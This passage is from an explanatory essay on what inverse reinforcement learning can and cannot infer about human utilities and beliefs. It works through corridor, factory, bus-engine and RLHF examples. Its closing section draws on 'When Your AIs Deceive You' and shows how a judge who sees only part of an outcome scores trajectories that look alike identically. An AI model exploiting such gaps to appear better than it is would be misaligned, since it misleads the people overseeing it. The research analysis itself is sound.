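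Whether the prediction fails depends on the utility's input. If the shaping term used the place a person actually reached, instead of the average place that "left" used to lead to, it would change when the destinations did, and the prediction would be right. That is why Ng, Harada and Russell could show that shaping preserves the best behaviour in every environment. But in the original log, turning left and reaching the café always happen together, so we can't tell from it which of them people like.

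The factory with a window has the same problem. Suppose the supplier improves and only 10% of replacement machines arrive worn, instead of 40%. Under the true utilities, operators become more willing to replace even good machines, and the share of good machines they run falls from 77.9% to 71.0%, but a log π utility still predicts 77.9%.

Which of these utilities we choose doesn't matter for imitating people in an unchanged environment, but economists usually want to predict the effects of a change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) used data collected under the high tax to estimate Danish buyers' preferences, then simulated lower taxes. They predicted that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and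 reduce carbon dioxide emissions. An estimate of log π could only have reproduced the purchases people made under the old tax. Because the tax varied so little, predictions like these depend heavily on the assumptions that select one utility from the family.

### Assumptions that remove the ambiguity

In the corridor, let u be how much more people enjoy turning left than turning right, and let c be how much better the café is than the room. The log of choices reveals only that

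u + 0.5c = 1

The true values are u = 0 and c = 2, while log π has u = 1 and c = 0. Each assumption below adds an equation.

Economists usually assume that one action has a known utility in every state. The utilities of 1 and −2 for running good and worn machines came from setting the utility of replacing a machine to 0. This is reasonable if the old machine is scrapped. But suppose the factory sells its old machines and gets 0.5 more for a good one. The same choice percentages then imply utilities of 1.41 for running a good machine and −1.73 for running a worn one. Both sets of utilities fit the log perfectly, so the observer has to find out about resale prices some other way.

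One can also assume that the utility depends only on the state and not on the action. In the corridor, this means u = 0 and so c = 2. Cao and colleagues show that the assumption is often testable, because it usually gives more equations than unknowns. In the factory, a utility that depended only on the machine's condition would explain the choices about good machines only if a good machine were worth 7.0 more than a worn one, and the choices about worn machines only if the difference were 5.2, so no such utility fits.

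Even when a utility function explains someone's choices, it may not be the only one that does. If someone alternates between day and night shifts whatever they do, adding 1 to the utility of every day shift and subtracting 1/γ from that of every night shift, where γ is the discount factor, changes none of their choices. Cao and colleagues prove that, with deterministic transitions, the utility is determined up to a constant exactly when a chain of links connects all the states, where two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them. They also point out that Fu and colleagues didn't specify precisely which actions this condition requires in an earlier result, on which adversarial inverse reinforcement learning relies.

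The assumption is plausible when people care only about the outcome, but less plausible when they also care about how they reached it. For example, someone can get the same seat by waiting in a queue or by pushing to the front, and most people care which they did.

A deadline can also help. Suppose the factory will close on a known date and its machines will then be worthless. On the last day operators have no future to consider, so the log-odds of running are 1 for good machines and −2 for worn ones. Choices on earlier days then show how much operators value having a good machine the next day. Cao and colleagues prove that such choices determine the utility up to a constant if the utility doesn't change over time, the worth of the final states is known, every state can occur at the same late date, and the available actions lead to paths that vary enough.

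### Watching people in different circumstances

Observing a second group with the same utility but a different discount factor can also separate u from c. If people with a discount factor of 0.25 turn left 62.2% of the time, their log-odds are 0.5, so u + 0.25c = 0.5. Together with the original equation, this gives u = 0 and c = 2. If both groups had turned left 73.1% of the time, the answer would have been u = 1 and c = 0.

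Cao and colleagues tested the idea on a randomly generated problem with ten states and five actions. They fitted a utility to choices made with a discount factor of 0.95, starting from six random initial guesses. Each fit reproduced the choices almost exactly but recovered the wrong utility, even though they gave the method the exact choice probabilities and transitions. When they added the choices of someone with the same utility and a discount factor of 0.25, every run came close to the true utility, up to a constant.

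Two discount factors always suffice in a class of problems with linear dynamics and quadratic utilities, but not in general. If people's actions have no influence on the next state, for example, adding the same number to every action's utility in one state changes no choice at any discount factor. Using two discount factors is also difficult in practice. An observer would have to find two groups with the same tastes but different patience, and know each group's discount factor, which can't be observed directly.

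A change in the environment is easier to find. After the swap in the corridor, people turn left 26.9% of the time, so u − 0.5c = −1, and again u = 0 and c = 2. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the utility up to a constant if they are different enough. They are different enough if, whenever changes to the two value functions leave the implied utilities equal for every state and action, at least one of the changes is a constant.

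The improved supplier satisfies this condition in the factory, so the observer no longer has to assume anything about resale. Let m be how much more the factory gets for a good old machine than for a worn one. Running a good machine instead of replacing it used to raise the chance of having a good one the next day by 20 percentage points, but with the new supplier it lowers that chance by 10 points. The choice percentages imply that a good machine is worth 1.45 + m more than a worn one with the old supplier and 1.19 + m more with the new one. The log-odds of running a good machine fall by 0.37 between the two suppliers, so

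0.9 × 0.2 × (1.45 + m) + 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.19 + m) = 0.37

This gives m = 0, apart from rounding. But an observer who recorded that operators ran 72% of good machines under the new supplier, instead of 71%, would estimate m at −0.2. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the choice percentages can cause large errors in the utility when the two environments are too similar.

Amin and Singh (2016) studied people in several environments chosen by the observer. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed that the observer can recover a utility that depends only on the state, up to its scale and level, even without softmax noise. All these methods assume that people's tastes stay the same when their circumstances change, and that people know about the change. If half the people in the corridor hadn't heard about the swap, the observer would wrongly conclude that people like turning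 left.

### Choosing among the utilities that remain

Without a second environment, an observer can pick the simplest utility that explains the choices. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, do this for utilities that may change over time, which are even more ambiguous because the shaping function can also differ at every step. They prove that one of their methods finds a utility with the fewest possible changes. The method works backwards from the end of the task, extending each period for as long as one fixed utility can explain all the choices in it.

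Their other method assumes that the utility at every step is a weighted sum of a few unknown features. If the utilities at different times form the columns of a matrix, the number of features needed is the rank of the matrix. Minimising the rank is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values instead, which is a convex problem.

Shehab and colleagues tested the first method on a 5 × 5 grid, with 50 steps per trajectory and a utility that changed five times. The method found all five changes when given the exact choice probabilities.

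| Recorded trajectories | Average number of changes found (true number: 5) |
| --- | --- |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

Eight million trajectories is a lot of data for a grid with 25 cells. With less data, the method produces a simpler explanation of the choices than the true one.

The second method was tested by moving the recovered utility to grids with new barriers or with cells that were hard to leave. Policies computed from it predicted the true agent's behaviour nearly as well as policies computed from the true utility. On the grid with barriers, utilities from two earlier methods predicted behaviour less well than keeping the old policy did. However, the true utility in this test was built as a combination of two features, so the second method's assumption was guaranteed to hold. Also, one of the earlier methods could only produce a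 utility that stayed the same over time.

In the corridor, neither idea of simplicity distinguishes the true utility from log π, because both functions stay the same over time and each needs only one feature.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) keeps every utility that fits the observed choices and picks the answer whose largest possible error is smallest. To estimate how much better one policy is than another, it computes the largest and smallest differences that these utilities allow and takes the midpoint, which is wrong by at most half the range.

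In the corridor, suppose the observer knows only that c is between 0 and 2. After the swap, the advantage of turning left is u − 0.5c, which equals 1 − c and so lies between −1 and 1. The robust estimate is 0, which could be off by as much as 1. The log therefore gives the observer no reason to recommend either direction, whereas an observer using log π would have confidently recommended left.

In Lazzati and Metelli's example, a simulated person, Alice, prefers some objects on a road to others. The learner receives six pieces of information about her tastes, including one demonstration and several comparisons. Under the utilities that fit this information, the advantage of one driving policy over another ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust answer is 0.2, which can be off by at most 0.82, and the true value is 0.39. Choosing an arbitrary utility that fits could have given an error of up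 to 1.64.

This method measures the learner's uncertainty without reducing it, so in the example the learner still can't tell which policy Alice prefers. The range would be infinite without limits on the utilities, which Lazzati and Metelli restrict to between 0 and 1 at each step. Because the method uses only the worst case, a far-fetched utility counts as much as a plausible one.

### When the choice rule is unknown too

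So far we have assumed that people follow a softmax with a known noise scale. An observer who doesn't know how people choose might try to learn the choice rule along with the utility, and prefer the simplest pair that explains the log. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved several impossibility theorems about this approach. According to the summary in Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a learner that prefers the simplest pair will always face degenerate solutions that don't satisfactorily separate preferences from irrationality.

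In the corridor, for example, these pairs all predict that people turn left 73.1% of the time:

- People follow a softmax, and the café is worth 2.
- People favour whatever is worse for them, choosing in proportion to the exponential of minus the Q-value, and the café is worth −2.
- People want nothing, and turn left 73.1% of the time out of habit.

The sensible explanation is at most slightly simpler than the alternatives. Any pairing of a utility with a decision rule that reproduces the behaviour must contain enough information to describe it. A rule that lists the choice probabilities, paired with a utility of zero, contains little more than that. The perverse explanation differs from the sensible one only by two extra minus signs, one on the utility and one in the decision rule.

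Watching people in more environments would give evidence against the explanation that they follow a fixed habit. It would not help distinguish the perverse explanation from the sensible one, because the minus signs always cancel and both predict the same choices in every environment. The two explanations still lead to opposite advice, and a robot that acted on the perverse one would try to keep people out of the café.

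### How wrong the choice rule can be

In practice the observer has to assume a choice rule, which will be at least slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate derive necessary and sufficient conditions on how far real behaviour can depart from the standard rules, including softmax choice, before the inferred utility becomes misleading.

The factory with a window shows that the kind of error matters. Assuming the wrong noise scale only rescales the estimated utilities, which doesn't change the ranking of any policies. But if operators pressed "run" without looking one time in five, and otherwise chose as before, they would run 24.7% of worn machines instead of 5.82%. An observer who assumes a softmax would then estimate the utility of running a worn machine at −0.33 instead of −2. If replacing a machine on the last day before closing cost 1, this observer would wrongly recommend running worn machines.

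Mistakes about which options people had can do similar damage. If no replacement crew works on Sundays, an observer who doesn't know this will think that operators like running worn machines on Sundays. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that such errors are sometimes catastrophic. They also cite Shah and colleagues (2019), who tried to learn the choice rule from data in a separate step and found this difficult in practice.

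### People who discount the future differently

Most methods assume that people discount exponentially, giving a reward t steps away a weight of γᵗ. Many behavioural studies suggest that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the difference with a gym example. Buying a membership has a utility of −1, exercising −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards 30.

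With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so buying the membership seems worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never buys it, while a resolute person buys it and sticks to the original plan. All three would behave identically with exponential discounting, the only form of discounting that keeps preferences consistent over time.

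Skalse and Abate define softmax versions of all three types. For the naive and sophisticated versions, they prove that choices determine the utility up to a generalised form of potential shaping, which again lowers all the Q-values in a state by the same amount. They show that even with unlimited data and the correct choice rule, the utility generally remains too ambiguous to find the best policy for someone who discounts differently.

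In the corridor, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 gives the next step a weight of 0.5, so we can again infer only that u + 0.5c = 1 from the log. A planner with an exponential discount factor of 0.9 needs to know u + 0.9c, which equals 1 + 0.4c. If c is 2 and u is 0, the planner should turn left. If c is −5 and u is 3.5, people make the same choices, but the planner should turn right. The same problem would arise if people discounted exponentially with a factor of 0.5, so it comes from the mismatch in discounting, not from hyperbolic discounting itself.

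This matters if a machine is supposed to help people follow through on their plans instead of copying their lapses. The theorems cover tasks that always end within a fixed number of steps, and they assume that the utility function could be any function. An observer who already knows something about the utility, such as that people don't care which way they turn, might still succeed.

### Whether modest assumptions are enough

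Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns simplicity alone, but people also rely on other assumptions when they infer each other's wishes. They assume, for instance, that hardly anyone wants to be burned, and that most people choose the better of two options when the difference is large and obvious. Even assumptions this weak rule out the perverse explanation in the corridor, if the observer has ever seen someone choose between a warm meal and a burnt hand.

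Knowing a few utilities in advance also lets the observer learn about the choice rule. Suppose some of the factory's machines are on fire and operators still press "run" on 20% of them. Nobody wants to run a burning machine, so the observer can conclude that operators press "run" automatically about 20% of the time. Correcting the 24.7% rate on worn machines for these automatic presses gives (0.247 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 6%, from which the observer recovers the correct utility of −2.

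There is some evidence that partial corrections like this are worthwhile. In experiments that Skalse and Abate describe, Chan and colleagues (2021) used several models of human bias from psychology. They found that a wrong choice rule can cause large errors in the inferred utility, but the errors shrink as the rule becomes more accurate.

The accuracy needed depends on the decision. The correction based on burning machines works only if operators are as inattentive to flames as they are to ordinary wear. If they always notice flames, they will never run a burning machine, so the observer will conclude that no presses are automatic and the estimate for worn machines will stay at −0.33.

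## Separating preferences from beliefs

An operator who runs a worn machine may not mind the damage, or may think the machine is in good condition. When the wear is hidden, the observer has to infer what operators believe as well as what they want. The difficulty depends on whether the operators can see the wear and, if they can't, on how much the observer knows about their beliefs.

### When only the chooser sees the state

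Suppose the factory's operators can hear whether a machine is worn, so they ignore the light, but the log records only the light's colour and what the operators did. With a noise scale of 1, they run 73.1% of good machines and 11.9% of worn ones. Since 20% of machines are worn after a green light and 60% after a red one, the operators run 60.9% of machines after green and 36.4% after red.

An observer who thinks that operators rely on the light would estimate the utilities of running good and worn machines at 0.94 and −1.56, instead of 1 and −2. An observer who knows that they can hear the wear would write

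0.8x + 0.2y = 0.609

0.4x + 0.6y = 0.364

where x and y are the shares of good and worn machines that operators run. The solution is x = 0.731 and y = 0.119, which gives the correct utilities.

This works because the log includes the light, which is correlated with the wear, and the observer knows how strong the correlation is. Without the light, the log would show only that operators run 48.6% of all machines, and the observer couldn't determine two utilities from one percentage.

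### When the observer knows the chooser's beliefs

Osa and colleagues treat experts who can't see everything as a separate problem from incomplete recordings of what experts did. Suppose the operators see only the light, as in the original factory, and the observer knows that their belief in wear is 0.2 after green and 0.6 after red. The log-odds of running a machine are then averages of the two unknown utilities, weighted by belief:

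0.8 r(good, run) + 0.2 r(worn, run) = 0.4

0.4 r(good, run) + 0.6 r(worn, run) = −0.8

The solution is again 1 and −2, so the operators' uncertainty adds no ambiguity as long as their beliefs vary. If the light were broken, every operator would have a belief of 0.4, and utilities of 3 and −5 would fit the log as well as 1 and −2. When decisions affect the future, potential shaping is another source of ambiguity, just as it is when everyone can see the state.

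Uncertainty can even make preferences easier to learn. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider people who choose between two actions and never make random errors. For example, a doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone who isn't having one incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat someone who is incurs a loss of 1 − c, so the best rule is to treat everyone whose probability of a heart attack is at least c. A doctor who always knew the diagnosis would make the same choices whatever the value of c. When the diagnosis is uncertain, an observer can infer c from the probability at which the doctor starts treating patients.

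In the factory, c is one third, the belief in wear at which replacing becomes better than running. Operators who always run after green and replace after red show only that c is between 0.2 and 0.6, so the loss from running a worn machine could be anything from 0.67 to 4. An instrument with more than two readings would narrow the range. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the estimate is within ε of c, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

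m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions, where p is roughly the density of cases near the threshold. If the operators' beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, p would be 1, and 74 decisions would be enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

The advantage of uncertain decisions depends on people not making random errors. If operators do make such errors, as in softmax choice, the share of worn machines they run shows how bad they think wear is, even when everyone can see it. Laidlaw and Russell doubt that people make such errors in obvious cases, since a doctor wouldn't decide at random to leave a clear heart attack untreated. If they are right, decisions in obvious cases reveal little about people's preferences.

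People may also ignore some of the evidence. In the factory with two readings, operators who remember only the second one run the machine after red then green and replace it after green then red. Both sequences should give a belief of 0.36, so a threshold on that belief can't explain the different choices, but a threshold on the belief given only the second reading can. Laidlaw and Russell prove that, under a smoothness condition, an observer can learn c without knowing in advance which evidence people use, but the number of decisions their guarantee requires grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

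They suggest using the method to test for unfairness, for example by comparing a doctor's thresholds for patients with and without insurance. A higher threshold for uninsured patients would suggest that the doctor cares less about missing their heart attacks. But this assumes that the doctor's probabilities are correct for both groups. A doctor who cares equally about everyone, but wrongly thinks that uninsured patients rarely have heart attacks, could treat the same patients as a doctor who cares less about the uninsured.

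### When the chooser's beliefs are unknown

Suppose the observer of the original factory doesn't know what operators believe. The log shows that running a machine is worth 0.4 after green and −0.8 after red. The observer knows that replacing a machine is worth 0 and running a good one is worth 1, but not L, the loss from running a worn one. If b is the belief in wear, running is worth 1 − (1 + L)b, so the beliefs must be

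0.6 / (1 + L) after green and 1.8 / (1 + L) after red

Any loss of at least 0.8 fits the log, because the beliefs can adjust to match it.

| | Loss of 2 | Loss of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief in wear after green | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Belief in wear after red | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Worth of running after green | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Worth of running after red | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Worth of running if wear has probability 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

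The last row shows why the difference matters. If an engineer finds that a machine has a 25% chance of being worn, the factory should run it if the loss is 2 and replace it if the loss is 4. The factory could not decide between the two by collecting more log entries.

A fact about the factory can determine the loss L. A Bayesian's beliefs after seeing the light must average to their prior belief. If the two lights are equally frequent, this average is 1.2/(1 + L). If the observer also knows that the operators' prior belief in wear is 0.4, the loss must be 2, since a loss of 4 would require a prior of 0.24.

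Knowing the light's reliability would also distinguish the two pairs of beliefs. A red light multiplies the odds of wear by 0.75/0.333 = 2.25 and a green light multiplies them by 0.25/0.667 = 0.375, so the odds after red should be six times the odds after green. Beliefs of 0.2 after green and 0.6 after red give this ratio of odds, while beliefs of 0.12 and 0.36 give a ratio of about 4.1.

Both solutions assume that operators follow Bayes' rule. Suppose they ignore how common wear is and start from even odds, a mistake called base-rate neglect. If their true loss is 2, an observer who expects their beliefs to average 0.4 will estimate the loss at 2.6. The observer would then replace a machine with a 30% chance of being worn, although the operators' utilities favour running it.

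The observer also has to know the noise scale and both of the other utilities. If the noise scale were 2 instead of 1, the same choice percentages would imply a loss of 2.5. If the utility of running a good machine were unknown, a value of 1.4, with −2.6 for running a worn one and beliefs of 0.25 and 0.55, would also fit both the log and the prior.

### Utilities that depend on the state

Economists have long known that choices alone don't separate probabilities from utilities if a prize can be worth more in some states than in others. Suppose someone would rather receive £10 if it rains than £10 if it stays dry. They may think rain is more likely, or expect to need a taxi when it rains. Leonard Savage, who showed in 1954 how to derive people's probabilities from their choices, had to assume that a prize is worth the same in every state.

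An action's expected utility depends only on the products p(s)u(s,a), where p(s) is the probability of state s and u(s,a) is the utility of action a in that state. Multiplying a state's probability by any positive number and dividing its utilities by the same number leaves the products unchanged. The new probabilities may not add up to 1, but rescaling them so that they do changes the value of every action by the same factor, so the best action stays the same.

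In the factory, operators with a prior of 0.25 and a loss of 4 have half the odds of wear and twice the loss of operators with a prior of 0.4 and a loss of 2. If neither group makes random errors, they will make the same decisions whatever evidence they see. With softmax choice, their decisions differ slightly, and after a red light the first group would run 24% of machines and the second 31%. So the solution based on the light's reliability depends on the softmax accurately describing how often people choose the worse action.

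### Assuming that people's beliefs are correct

Economists usually assume rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The observer can then estimate the probabilities from data and treat them as the chooser's beliefs. Rawat and Rust call this a strong identifying assumption.

The assumption fails if people's information is out of date. Suppose the factory has switched to better machines, only 10% of which are worn, but nobody has told the operators. The correct probability that a machine is worn is now 0.04 after green and 0.2 after red, but the operators still act on 0.2 and 0.6. An observer who assumes rational expectations would estimate the utilities of running good and worn machines at 0.7 and −6.8, and so mistake the operators' outdated beliefs for an extreme aversion to running worn machines.

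Sometimes the observer knows the utility and can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which Anderson and colleagues (2025) assume that professional tennis players get a utility of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. The players' serve directions then reveal how they think each direction affects their chance of winning, given some restrictions on the form of those beliefs.

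Chang, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give a general result for choosers who never see the state but update their beliefs correctly. The observer sees the same observations as the chooser and also records the actions. Their theorem says that the observer can determine the utilities of all other actions, along with the transition and observation probabilities, if five things are known:

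- the chooser's initial belief
- the number of hidden states
- the discount factor
- the distribution of the preference shocks
- the utility of one reference action in every state

The proof first determines how the hidden state behaves from the frequency of each observation after each history. The observer can then calculate what a Bayesian would believe at every point in the log. Treating these beliefs as the states, the observer can use the log-odds and the reference action to find the expected utilities, as in the factory with a window. The way the expected utilities vary with the belief gives the utility in each hidden state.

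Chang and colleagues say that two periods of data are enough to determine how the hidden state behaves, but their argument requires data in which the starting beliefs differ. The factory's light is red half the time, and two readings in a row are both red for 29.2% of machines. A light that is red for 25% of worn machines and 66.7% of good ones would produce the same figures. An observer who assumed the light worked this way would take red as a sign of good condition and conclude that operators prefer running worn machines to good ones. Readings from a batch with 10% worn machines would rule out this second light, because it would be red for 62.5% of them, while the real light would be red for 37.5%. The starting beliefs do vary in Chang and colleagues' simulation.

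Chang and colleagues argue that if the initial belief is unknown, the set of possible answers shrinks to the true one as the histories get longer. This requires the initial belief to lose its influence, a property called filter stability that Q-learning with a finite window also relies on. Filter stability can fail if the hidden state never changes. For example, an operator who starts out certain that a machine is good will stay certain whatever the light shows. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the utilities are identifiable when the number of hidden states is unknown.

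### Replacing bus engines

Chang and colleagues' estimator follows the order of the proof. It first fits the hidden dynamics to the observations, then calculates the beliefs. Finally, it searches for the utility much as Rust's nested fixed point algorithm does, but with beliefs as the states. The search stops at a local optimum, which may not be the best solution overall.

They applied it to a problem much like the factory's. A bus engine is in good or bad condition, and a manager who sees only the bus's mileage decides each month whether to replace the engine. They simulated 3,000 buses over 100 periods, then fitted their own model and one that ignores the hidden condition to the simulated data.

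| Cost, in the model's units | True value | Hidden-condition model | Mileage-only model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance, good engine | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Maintenance, bad engine | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Replacement | 9.243 | 9.231 | 9.811 |

The mileage-only model estimates a single maintenance cost, which was close to the true cost for a bad engine but more than five times the true cost for a good one. Someone who used it to budget for a fleet in good condition would greatly overestimate the fleet's maintenance costs.

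Chang and colleagues report the error as a 12.9% drop in log-likelihood. On average, the mileage-only model gave each period's recorded events a probability about 12% lower than their model did.

They also analysed real records of buses with 1975 GMC engines, which Rust studied in 1987, and report that their model improved the log-likelihood by 17.7%. This figure isn't comparable with the 12.9% from the simulation, where they divided by the worse model's log-likelihood instead of the better model's. Dividing by the better model's in both cases gives 14.7% for the simulation and 17.7% for the real records. The likelihood also covers mileage, so some of the gain may come from predicting how far buses drive rather than when managers replace engines.

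For an engine with 300,000 miles, the estimates imply monthly maintenance costs of about $28 in good condition and $120 in bad condition, in 1985 dollars. The estimate for good engines is imprecise, with a standard error as large as the estimate. Engines in bad condition were also driven less, which Chang and colleagues attribute to how managers assigned routes. But the model infers condition partly from persistently low monthly mileage, so it might sometimes classify a good engine on a quiet route as bad.

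### Asking people what they expect

The economist Charles Manski argued in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that researchers should ask people for their subjective probabilities instead of assuming them. Different combinations of preferences and expectations can explain the same choices, and answers about expectations help tell these combinations apart.

In the factory, one answer from the operators would be enough to determine the loss from running a worn machine. If they say that a machine is worn with probability 0.6 after red, the loss is 2, and if they say 0.36, it is 4. A second answer would test the other assumptions. If operators say 0.6 after red and 0.3 after green, running a good machine can't be worth 1, because the probability after red would then have to be three times the probability after green to fit the log. The two answers would instead imply utilities of 1.6 for running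 a good machine and −2.4 for running a worn one.

People's answers can be inaccurate, of course. An operator who rounds 60% to "fifty-fifty" would lead the observer to estimate a loss of 2.6. Researchers can encourage careful answers by paying people according to a scoring rule. For instance, someone who reports a probability q could lose (1 − q)² if the machine is worn and q² if it is good. With a belief of b, the expected loss is

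b(1 − q)² + (1 − b)q²

which is smallest when q = b, so honesty is the best strategy.

However, the scoring rule works only if money is worth the same in both states. Suppose operators lose their bonus when the machine is worn, so money matters twice as much to them then. An operator who believes the machine is worn with probability 0.6 would do best to report 1.2/(1.2 + 0.4) = 0.75, and the observer would estimate a loss of 1.4. Unpaid questions avoid this incentive, but they give people less reason to think carefully.

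### Explaining choices by false beliefs

When the observer can't ask people what they want or believe, it can judge how plausible many combinations of utilities and beliefs are. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this with Bayes' rule. Its model starts with a prior over people's utilities, beliefs, noise scales and ways of discounting the future, then raises the probability of combinations that make the observed choices likely.

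In one example, someone looking for lunch takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. They may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed, or they may have preferred the café and taken the long route to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop. The route is evidence that they like noodles if the model assumes they thought the noodle shop was open, but it is no evidence either way if the model assumes they knew it was closed.

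Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 people knew that the person in the story was well informed and had seen that person choose the café before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 71 people wrote their own explanations without this information. False beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation in their explanations, and the model ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest.

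The third experiment showed 50 people someone who chose the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 59% that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the participants inferred the same preference. Evans and colleagues report that a majority agreed with the model, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. But 7 points is the standard error for 50 people. A 95% margin would be about 14 points, so the result is consistent with an even split.

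These experiments test whether the model reasons as people do. They can't show that the model or people are right about what someone wants, because the characters in the stories were invented. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

A prior also doesn't remove the ambiguity in the factory. Suppose an observer starts with uniform priors over beliefs and over losses from 0 to 5. Even after unlimited data, every loss from 0.8 to 5 remains possible, with a probability density proportional to 1/(1 + L)². The observer would assign a 57% probability to a loss below 2, but the priors alone determine how probability is distributed between 0.8 and 5. A better prior would help, such as one under which operators are unlikely to misjudge a light they see every day.

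### People who are still learning

People can also be unsure about their own utilities. A new operator, for instance, may not know how much damage a worn machine does. Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, point out that such beliefs are harder to reconstruct than beliefs about the state. The observer can see the light that led an operator to think a machine was worn, but not the experiences that formed the operator's opinion of worn machines.

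Their main application is liver transplantation, where they want to know how the weights doctors give to different features of patients and organs have changed over the years. One method assumes that the decision maker starts with a normal distribution over these weights and updates it by Bayes' rule. It alternates between estimating the true weights and starting belief, and sampling the beliefs the decision maker might have held along the way. The other assumes only that behaviour changes smoothly.

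*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) asks what an observer can be guaranteed to learn about the preferences of someone who is still learning. It first considers a no-regret learner, whose average shortfall from the best fixed choice shrinks to zero. The observer can learn which action is best by always guessing the learner's most recent action, but there is no general way to learn how much better that action is than the others. Someone who orders the same dish every day may love it or may like every dish on the menu equally, and has no regret in either case.

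The observer can do more if the learner chooses actions using a softmax based on estimates that approach the true utilities. The observer can then count how often the learner has chosen each action and calculate log-odds from the counts. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this method shrinks to zero if the learner's estimates improve fast enough.

Suppose the wear is visible and a new operator treats the first 100 worn machines as if running them were worth 0, then learns that running a worn machine is worth −2. The operator runs half of the first 100 and 11.9% of later ones. The observer's estimate of that value is −1.68 after 1,000 worn machines and −1.96 after 10,000. An observer who knew when the learning had stopped could discard the first 100 choices and get a more accurate estimate.

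The guarantee requires a known noise scale and a known total for the utilities, and it applies only once the learner has tried every action. It also becomes weaker if the learner rarely chooses some action, as with other methods that use log-odds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list as an open problem whether the observer can be guaranteed to find a nearly optimal action for this kind of learner. For a single repeated decision, a guarantee seems to follow from their result. If every estimated utility is within e of the truth, the action with the highest estimate is worth at most 2e less than the best one. When actions have later consequences, their method estimates Q-values, so the observer still has to separate an action's immediate utility from the value of what follows it.

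## Learning from comparisons by people who see only part of the outcome

People often find it easier to say which of two outcomes is better than to demonstrate a task or put a number on a result. The factory's owner may not know what utility to give a worn machine, but can look at the records of two days and say which day went better. If the records show everything that happened on both days, the owner doesn't have to predict anything, so the owner's beliefs don't affect the answer. Those beliefs matter again when the records leave something out.

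### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual model of such judgements comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If G(A) and G(B) are the returns of two trajectories, the judge prefers A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

This is softmax choice between two trajectories, with a noise scale of 1/β.

To learn from comparisons, the learner uses a network to assign a utility to each step of a trajectory, and adds these up. It then adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. Finally, it trains a policy on the learned utility. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies use it to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

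With unlimited comparisons, the learner knows how often the judge prefers A to B, and the log-odds of that frequency, divided by β, equal G(A) − G(B). The learner can compute this difference for every pair, so it knows the return of every possible trajectory up to one constant. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, credit this result to Skalse and colleagues. The constant adds the same amount to the expected return of every policy, so unlimited comparisons determine the optimal policy.

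Comparisons don't always determine the utility function behind the returns. In the corridor, where everyone who turns left reaches the café, comparing complete visits shows only that u + 0.5c = 1, just as watching people's choices does. That is enough to act well in the corridor as it is, but if the café and the empty room swap places, new trajectories become possible that no judge has compared.

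The model also assumes that the judge always prefers one option or is indifferent. Someone who compares a fast drive with a safe one may think that neither is better overall, and researchers commonly discard such answers. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, keep these answers under a separate label and treat them as evidence that two objectives conflict. This makes the model harder to fit. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that treats such conflicts sensibly has a loss that is convex in the differences in utility.

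### What a standard learner infers from a partial view

Lang and colleagues consider an agent that sees the full state and a judge who sees only observations. The judge has a belief B(s|o), which is the probability of each complete trajectory s given the observations o. The judge compares expected returns under that belief:

P(o preferred to o′) = σ(β(Σ_s B(s|o) G(s) − Σ_s B(s|o′) G(s)))

A standard learner doesn't know this. It interprets the log-odds as a difference between true returns. If each trajectory always produces the same observations O(s), it therefore infers, up to a constant,

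G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′|O(s)) G(s′)

The judge scores a trajectory s by the return they expect after seeing what s looks like. Two trajectories that look the same to the judge get the same score, even if one is much worse.

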